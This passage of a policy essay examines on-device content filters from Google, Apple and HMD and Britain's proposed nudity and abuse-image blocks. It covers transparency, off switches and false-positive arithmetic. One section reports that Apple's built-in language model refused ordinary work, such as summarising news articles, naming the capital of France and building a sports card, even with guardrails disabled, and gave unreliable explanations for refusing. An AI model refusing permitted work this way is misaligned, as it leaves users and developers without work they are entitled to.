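Proof of absence would be especially useful against political censorship. A human-rights group could ask for proof that a famous photograph of the Tiananmen protests was not on the list, and the company could not truthfully provide it if the photograph was there. But the group can only ask about pictures it thinks of, and a proof about one photograph does not cover a different photograph of the same scene.

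The groups that give approval could be careless or under pressure from the same government. Their certificate also would not reveal the altered image in Jain's attack, because that image is itself illegal. Scheffler and colleagues distinguish trust in the hash set from trust in the software that uses it, and accept that technology alone cannot fully resolve either problem.

Notice of mistakes matters most when a filter reports people, since users can already see when a filter blocks something.

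Nudity filters are much easier to check because adult nudity is usually legal. A university or consumer group can collect nude photographs of consenting adults, along with paintings, medical pictures, beach scenes and pictures of breastfeeding. It can then measure how often the filter is wrong and whether the filter makes more mistakes with some skin colours or body shapes, and publish the results without the company's permission.

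Britain's planned filter is an important exception because its main purpose is to stop children from taking nude pictures of themselves, and an independent tester cannot lawfully collect such pictures to see how many it misses. Outsiders could measure false alarms on ordinary family photographs, but only bodies with special legal authority could measure the misses. Lord Nash's filter for adults' phones would be even harder to check because everything it is supposed to catch is illegal to possess.

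### Finding out who asked for a change

None of these technical checks shows why a rule changed. Google's log entries have no field for a reason, and its release notes have not given one either. APKMirror's *Download Android System SafetyCore 1.0.756819452 APK* (2025) reproduces the notes for a May 2025 version, which consist of one sentence announcing that SafetyCore was launching to support safety features. APKMirror's *What's new in Android System SafetyCore 1.0.915497766* has the same sentence for a later version. Malwarebytes had earlier checked Android's October 2024 security bulletin and found no mention of SafetyCore.

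Courts and parliaments leave better records. In the Newzbin2 case, anyone could read which film studios wanted the block, which law they relied on and why the judge agreed. Informal influence is harder to trace, for example in Apple's decision to extend its nudity filter to some British adults.

A company could publish a register of changes to its filters, listing the date, the software version, the affected category, the countries covered, and any government or company that had asked for the change. This would cost little compared with building the filter. But a government might order the company to keep a request secret, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the register was complete. The transparency log would help a little, because outsiders could at least ask about any version that had no matching explanation in the register. The log could not expose a secret rule that was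 added for everyone and described as a routine improvement.

### Publication and evasion

The main argument for keeping the rules secret is that publishing them helps people get around them. A scammer who can read the phrases a phone looks for will choose different ones. An offender with usable hashes of known abuse images could alter a picture until it no longer matched.

This argument is strongest for hash lists, which a company can keep encrypted even on the phone, as Apple planned to do in 2021. It is weaker for classifiers and word lists that a phone has to use in readable form, because a skilled attacker can extract them. Outsiders have obtained NeuralHash, SafetyCore's model and Apple's safety files. Hiding such rules still stops casual evaders, who will not take a phone's software apart, but it also keeps most honest critics from examining the rules.

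Companies could publish many of their filters' rules and error rates without giving much help to people trying to evade them. An offender learns almost nothing from reading that a phone blocks nudity, that the rule exempts medical pictures, or that the filter wrongly blocks one beach photograph in 500. Parents and teenagers would find this information useful. The exact phrases a scam filter looks for are more sensitive, so a company could show them to independent auditors first and publish them once scammers had stopped using them.

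Secrecy is harder to justify for political rules. A government may keep its forbidden keywords secret to prevent evasion, as China does with much of its testing material, but this also prevents people from learning what is banned and objecting to it. Preventing evasion is a weak reason to keep such a rule secret unless the ban itself is justified.

If filters took a written policy as input, the rules would be easier to publish because they would already be in words. A phone maker could publish the policy for each country and put its hash in a transparency log, so anyone could check that a phone carried the published version. Testers would still have to check how closely the model follows the policy.

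## Whether owners can and should be able to switch the filter off

An owner who cannot find out what a filter blocks can still protect themselves by turning it off. This limits the harm from a hidden or unwelcome blocked category even if no auditor finds it. But the people a filter is meant to stop can turn it off too.

British ministers have cited the off switch in defending their planned nudity block. In a House of Lords debate on 9 June, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Young of Acton, director of the Free Speech Union, warned that surveillance powers never stay narrow. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that adults could switch the filter off after verifying that they were over 18. Lord Nash's proposed filter against abuse images would have no off switch.

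### Picture filters from Google and Apple

Adults and unsupervised teenagers can turn Google's nudity warnings on or off themselves. On a supervised account, only the parent can do so, through Google's Family Link app. Google acknowledges that the filter sometimes flags harmless pictures and misses nude ones.

Owners can also try to remove SafetyCore, the component that does the checking. In February 2025, Malwarebytes published instructions to open the phone's list of apps, show the system apps, select SafetyCore and choose "Uninstall". If the phone doesn't offer that option, the owner may only be able to disable SafetyCore or turn off its internet access. Google's *Manage system services settings* describes similar controls for Android's system services in general, and warns that turning them off may affect the phone's performance. Google recommends keeping SafetyCore installed.

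Deleting SafetyCore may not remove it permanently. All Things How, a site of technical guides, mentions users who found that it kept reinstalling itself. Automatic updates are a plausible cause, and it is unclear from these anecdotes how often this happens. Removing SafetyCore changes little for most adults, because it checks nothing in Google Messages unless the warnings are on. But if it returns after an owner deletes it, Google has overruled the owner's decision about their own phone.

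Apple lets parents turn Communication Safety, its filter for children's accounts, on or off. Parents can also enter their passcode to review a flagged picture before deciding whether a child under 13 may see it. In iOS 27, Apple added a slider that lets them uncover small parts of the picture during this review.

### Guardrails that only app developers can relax

Owners have no comparable switch for the guardrails around Apple's built-in language model. App developers can use a permissive setting for tasks that transform existing text, such as summarising an article. An Apple engineer recommended this setting in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* after developers complained that the guardrails were blocking ordinary news. The setting is in the app's code, so users cannot change it.

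One developer in the thread tested an app on a personal journal, and the guardrails blocked an entry about a violent crime against a friend. The developer called this censorship, "however well intentioned", and asked Apple to make the guardrails configurable. Another developer found that a test version would not name the capital of France but would answer the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. Apple corrected the mistake quickly, and the next test version answered both questions. Until then, an owner could only wait or find an app with a different model.

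The permissive setting works only when the model writes ordinary text, not in guided generation, where the model fills in a form that an app can turn into something like a player card. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the maker of a snooker app reported that the model described the player Judd Trump in plain text with the setting on, but the same question caused an error when the app asked for a card.

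Even with the guardrails off, the model can refuse because of its own training. The maker of a news app gave several examples in *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, including an article about a political figure's possible influence over the Federal Reserve's board. The model called that article unsafe. An Apple engineer warned that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not an accurate error message, so the developer could not rely on it to find out which rule had caused the refusal.

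### HarmBlock on the HMD Fuse

The HMD Fuse, a children's smartphone from the Finnish company HMD, has a nudity filter that its user cannot remove. The filter is SafeToNet's HarmBlock, which the British government cites as proof that its plan is feasible. According to HMD's *Can the HarmBlock AI be removed or circumvented?*, HarmBlock is part of the operating system, and only a companion app for parents can disable it.

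HarmBlock checks what is on the screen, so it can cover every app without the app makers' cooperation. TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* reported that the HarmBlock+ version takes a snapshot every six to seven seconds and analyses it on the phone. If it relies on these snapshots alone, a picture could be visible for several seconds before the next check.

SafeToNet's founder, Richard Pursey, told TechRadar that HarmBlock+ "can't be removed, tricked, or worked around", but HMD's *What is the purpose of the HarmBlock AI?* says the filter cannot guarantee complete accuracy. The New World's *The evangelicals who want to control kids’ mobile phones* found no clear information about the filter's error rates and no sign that independent researchers had tested it. It also disputed the government's claim that HarmBlock stops the camera when it detects a child, because SafeToNet claims to detect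 only nudity, not age.

Parents who buy a Fuse have chosen a locked filter for their child and can change their minds. If a law required the same lock on every phone, they would lose that choice.

### Models that owners run themselves

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer decides whether to load a separate filter, such as Shieldstral. The model's developer may recommend one but cannot enforce its use. People can also undo the model's safety training.

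A developer can instead try to leave a dangerous capability out during training, so that a filter has less to block. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model.

Moonshot's method takes the decision away from the owner without locking anything on the owner's computer. It also withholds the material from people who defend networks. It can only limit what a model produces, so it cannot replace a filter on a phone's camera or incoming messages.

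### Filters that protect the owner

Adults should be able to turn off filters that exist for their own benefit. The filter's mistakes and the content it would have caught both affect them, and they usually know which bothers them more. For example, someone who photographs wounds for work may not need a gore warning.

The best argument against an easy switch is that people may turn the filter off under pressure. A scammer who has persuaded a pensioner to move their savings to a "safe" account can also persuade them to disable scam warnings. A controlling partner could do the same. This is a good reason to make the switch slower, perhaps with an hour's delay that would outlast most scam calls, but not to remove it, because the pensioner would then have to live with every false alarm.

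### Filters that protect a child using the device

If a child can switch the filter off, anyone who can manipulate the child may be able to get it switched off too. An offender who can get a child to undress in front of a camera can probably get the child to change a setting first.

Parents are therefore the obvious people to control the switch, since most know their child's maturity much better than Apple or a minister does. But some parents take part in the abuse. Nash told the Lords that an estimated one in 100 children in the Philippines is coerced into making abuse material, often with their parents' consent, according to the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. A filter that parents could switch off would not protect those children. Neither would Britain's planned block, because a parent could pass the age check and film the abuse on an adult's phone. These gaps are a strong argument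 for Nash's broader filter.

Suppose a father proves his age, turns the nudity block off and later gives his old phone to his nine-year-old daughter. Unless he resets it, the phone still treats its user as an adult. Baroness Lloyd said a reset would be all a parent had to do, but some parents will not know about it, and others will skip it so that the child can keep the phone's apps. Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, also asked about young people who stay on old operating systems. The government intends to cover old phones, but a phone that no longer gets updates cannot receive the filter.

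Children can also borrow a phone that an adult still uses, as Big Brother Watch pointed out. Apple and Google could reduce both problems by tying the exemption to a person instead of a device. The phone could require a scan of the adult's fingerprint or face before displaying a blocked picture, using the sensors that already unlock the phone. This would briefly interrupt the adult, but no data would have to leave the phone.

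A 17-year-old is a harder case. The UK government plans to apply the same rule to 17-year-olds as to seven-year-olds. British law lets a 17-year-old have sex but generally prohibits indecent photographs of anyone under 18, so a camera block would partly enforce existing law. It might also stop a girl from photographing a lump in her breast for a doctor, and her parents could not lift the block unless they verified the phone as their own.

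Blackmailers also target older teenagers, who may be frightened enough to dismiss repeated warnings. But a 17-year-old will be free to turn off the block within a year, and may borrow an adult's phone until then. A strict block at 17 seems most justified for sending pictures, because the picture gives the blackmailer power over the sender. The case is weaker for received or published pictures, which could include art and medical advice. For those, a warning that older teenagers can dismiss, as Apple and Google now provide, seems a better balance.

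### Filters that protect someone else

A filter against abuse images mainly protects the children in them, who cannot ask a stranger to keep it on. Nash described a survivor who sees a man staring at her in the street and wonders whether he has watched her being raped. People have viewed some victims' images tens of millions of times. Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat peer, added that offenders now use AI to make new abuse images of adult survivors. An offender's wish to turn off the filter matters very little compared with this harm, and an off switch would let the people the filter is meant to stop disable it.

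The best argument for a switch is that everyone else who owns a phone has done nothing to justify a compulsory check and cannot read the classifier's rules. Signal, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Children’s phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026), called the promise of on-device checking "cold comfort" because a government could detect nudity now and political speech later. A switch would give adults some protection against that. A government that added political speech might also abolish the switch, but this would require another visible change.

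A doctor who examines a child for signs of abuse may have to photograph injuries, and a classifier could easily mistake those photos for CSAM. Under the government's plan, the doctor could turn off the filter by proving their age. Nash's filter has no exemption for doctors, so a wrong block could prevent the doctor from recording evidence of the crime the filter is meant to stop. Hospitals could use ordinary cameras, which his proposal does not initially cover, but a family doctor may have only a phone.

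A survivor might also need to get past the filter. Suppose a blackmailer sends a 16-year-old a picture of her abuse at age 12. Hiding it would spare her from seeing it again. But if the phone deleted the message or stopped her from forwarding it, she might lose evidence for the police and might be unable to submit the picture to the Internet Watch Foundation's Report Remove service. A filter should hide such a picture without deleting it, and still let her report it.

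Child-safety organisations also distinguish children's devices from devices in general. The IWF's *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026) calls for "introducing" nudity blocks on children's devices, but only for "considering" mandatory blocks on abuse images across all devices.

### How many blocks would be wrong

Nash told the Lords that the remaining problem was to reach "very high accuracy levels, at 99%" with false positives under 1 per cent. Even a filter that met these targets would make many mistakes, because prohibited images are rare.

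Accuracy normally means the share of all images that a filter sorts correctly. If two images in 10,000 are prohibited, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.98 per cent accurate. Nash presumably meant that the filter should catch 99 per cent of prohibited images, and the calculation below uses that meaning.

Suppose a phone handles 10,000 images a month, of which two are prohibited. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the filter makes

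2 × 0.99 ≈ 2 correct blocks and 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100 wrong ones.

About 98 per cent of the filter's blocks are therefore mistakes. The 99 and 1 per cent figures come from Nash, but he wanted false positives below 1 per cent, so 100 wrong blocks is the upper limit. The totals of 10,000 images and two prohibited ones are illustrative. Most people's phones presumably contain no prohibited images, so every block on those phones would be a mistake.

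The table keeps the other assumptions and changes the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Wrong blocks a month | Correct blocks a month | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 66% |

Even a national average of two prohibited images per phone a month may be too high. The New World quoted Big Brother Watch's director, Silkie Carlo, as saying that 50 million British adults use the internet. If each had one phone, that average would mean 100 million prohibited images a month. Nash put the number of British offenders at well over half a million. If there were 500,000, each would have to handle 200 images a month to reach that total. The same phones would make up to 5 billion wrong blocks.

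Some people would also see far more mistakes than others. TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024) gives the example of children in a swimming pool, whom Apple's filter might flag as nude even if they all wore swimsuits. Swimming coaches and parents of toddlers would probably see many images wrongly blocked, while someone who mostly photographs food might see none.

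A filter that scans the whole screen makes more decisions. At one snapshot every 6.5 seconds, three hours of daily use produces about 50,000 snapshots a month. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would mean about 500 wrong flags a month, or 17 a day, though many would come from the same picture staying on the screen. The 1 per cent rate is only an illustration, and SafeToNet's may be much lower.

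Bergmann cites a figure from Germany's federal police as a sign of how often detection goes wrong. Almost half of the roughly 206,000 tips they received from the United States in 2024 were not relevant under German criminal law. The figure is better evidence of problems with reporting systems than of classifier errors, since a detector can correctly identify a picture that is legal in Germany.

A filter's mistakes do more harm when the owner can't override them. One hundred mistaken warnings a month are annoying but can each be dismissed with a tap, whereas the same number of blocks without an override could include pictures of a child's first swim or the only photograph of an injury. Ministers wanted further work on accuracy before backing Nash's filter, and that work is much more important if the filter has no off switch.

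A hash list would cause far fewer mistakes than a classifier. At the error rate Apple measured for NeuralHash in 2021, the same phone would wrongly block about one picture every 280 years. But the list would miss new pictures and livestreams, both of which Nash wants to stop.

### The price of each arrangement

Under Britain's plan, adults could switch the filter off only by proving their age. ISPreview's *Government look to impose mandatory age verification on UK Smartphones* (2026) noted that a law aimed at children would therefore affect adults too. If, for illustration, 1 per cent of Carlo's 50 million adults could not or would not prove their age, half a million people would be left with a filter meant for children. They would probably include many who have no passport or bank card.

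Age checks also create records. Ministers have told companies not to collect any data, but Malwarebytes argued that some record-keeping seems likely if executives can face personal liability, because someone would have to show what the system had done. A list of adults who had unlocked nudity would be particularly sensitive. Companies could avoid creating one by checking everyone's age during phone setup and storing only a yes or no on the device. Nobody could then infer from the check that a person wanted to see nude pictures, but more people would have to be checked.

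A filter with no off switch, like Nash's, needs no age checks, but the phone's owner must be unable to remove it. Owners who can install another operating system can remove any filter built into the old one. iPhones start only software that Apple has signed, so their owners already lack this option. Google's Pixel phones let owners unlock the startup software and install alternatives such as GrapheneOS, which leaves out SafetyCore. To make a filter "tamper-proof", as Nash proposes, Google would probably have to stop allowing this or allow only operating systems that include an approved filter.

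People have good reasons to use alternative operating systems, such as stronger security, less contact with Google, or the ability to keep using a phone after its manufacturer stops updating it. Locking the phone would take these options away. It would also give the vendor and the state more power over the filter, because an owner who objected to a new category of filtered content could no longer replace the software that enforced it.

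Even if owners could not switch the filter off, an offender could avoid it by using a laptop or a camera, or by bringing a phone from abroad. Ministers could extend the law to laptops, but they would then have to lock down the computers that programmers and students use to run their own software. Further measures to stop determined offenders would also place more restrictions on everybody else.

A filter that any adult can switch off would burden honest owners least, but it would also do least to stop offenders, because committed ones would turn it off. It would still protect people who come across abuse images by accident, and a warning might discourage someone who is curious but has not yet looked for more. Benjamin told the Lords that 77 per cent of offenders had found abuse material on the open web, where such a warning could appear early, but she did not give evidence that warnings change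 what these people do next.

### Options between a switch and a lock

Several arrangements would give people some control without an instant off switch. The table shows how four of them would work in the cases above. The last column covers the survivor's interest in stopping others from viewing the images.

| Option | Parent's old phone | Doctor's clinical photographs | Teenager of 17 | Survivor of abuse |
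|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override after a delay | A child can wait too, unless an adult must also approve | Too slow while the patient is in the room | Gives time to seek help, but a blackmailer can wait | Offenders can wait |
| Appeal to a reviewer | Does not correct a phone set up for an adult | Too slow, and shows the patient's picture to a stranger | Shows an intimate picture to a stranger | Corrects mistakes without letting offenders through |
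| Parental control | Works if the parent sets up the phone again | Irrelevant to the doctor's own phone | Depends on the parent | Does not stop adult offenders |
| Owner-chosen categories | Works only if the parent chooses for the child | Lets the doctor allow medical pictures | Could allow art and health advice | Offenders would deselect abuse images |

A delay helps most when someone is under pressure that will soon pass, so it suits scam warnings well. It would do less against sexual blackmail, because an offender may have been talking to a child for weeks, but it would give the child a chance to tell somebody. The phone could offer a helpline during the delay.

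Appeals would conflict with the promise that nothing leaves the phone, because an owner would have to send a private picture to a reviewer. If the filter had been right, that picture would be illegal. Reviewers would also receive 50 million pictures a month if people appealed against 1 per cent of 5 billion wrong blocks. Checking them at one a minute would take about 5,000 full-time reviewers.

A phone could handle part of the appeal by running a second, slower model on each blocked picture. If both models had a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and their mistakes were independent, only 0.01 per cent of innocent pictures would fail both checks. The owner in the example would then see about one wrong block a month instead of 100. Together, the models would still catch about 98 per cent of prohibited pictures. Real models would do worse because they tend to make mistakes on the same pictures,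 but the phone could run the second check without showing the picture to a stranger.

Parental control works best for young children, though parents can be too strict or too lenient with it. Apple's slider is a sensible addition because a parent can recognise a harmless picture of a swimming pool by revealing only part of the image. The slider would suit a seven-year-old better than a 17-year-old, who may not want a parent to see any of the picture.

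Letting owners choose which categories to block is the best option for filters that protect the owner. If the filter used a model that follows written policies, someone could hide gore and allow nudity, or write a rule about a subject that upsets them. Developers have already asked Apple for adjustable guardrails. But a filter meant to protect other people cannot offer this choice, because offenders would turn off the one category that applied to them.

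For abuse images, the most defensible locked filter would be a narrow one that uses an audited hash list to block known pictures, keeps them available for a report to the police and sends nothing by itself. It would rarely make mistakes, so honest owners would lose much less by being unable to switch it off. Classifiers for new images could give warnings that adults can override until independent tests show that the classifiers make very few mistakes. This would disappoint Nash, because it would not stop an adult from filming new abuse, and owners who use alternative operating systems would still object to the lock.
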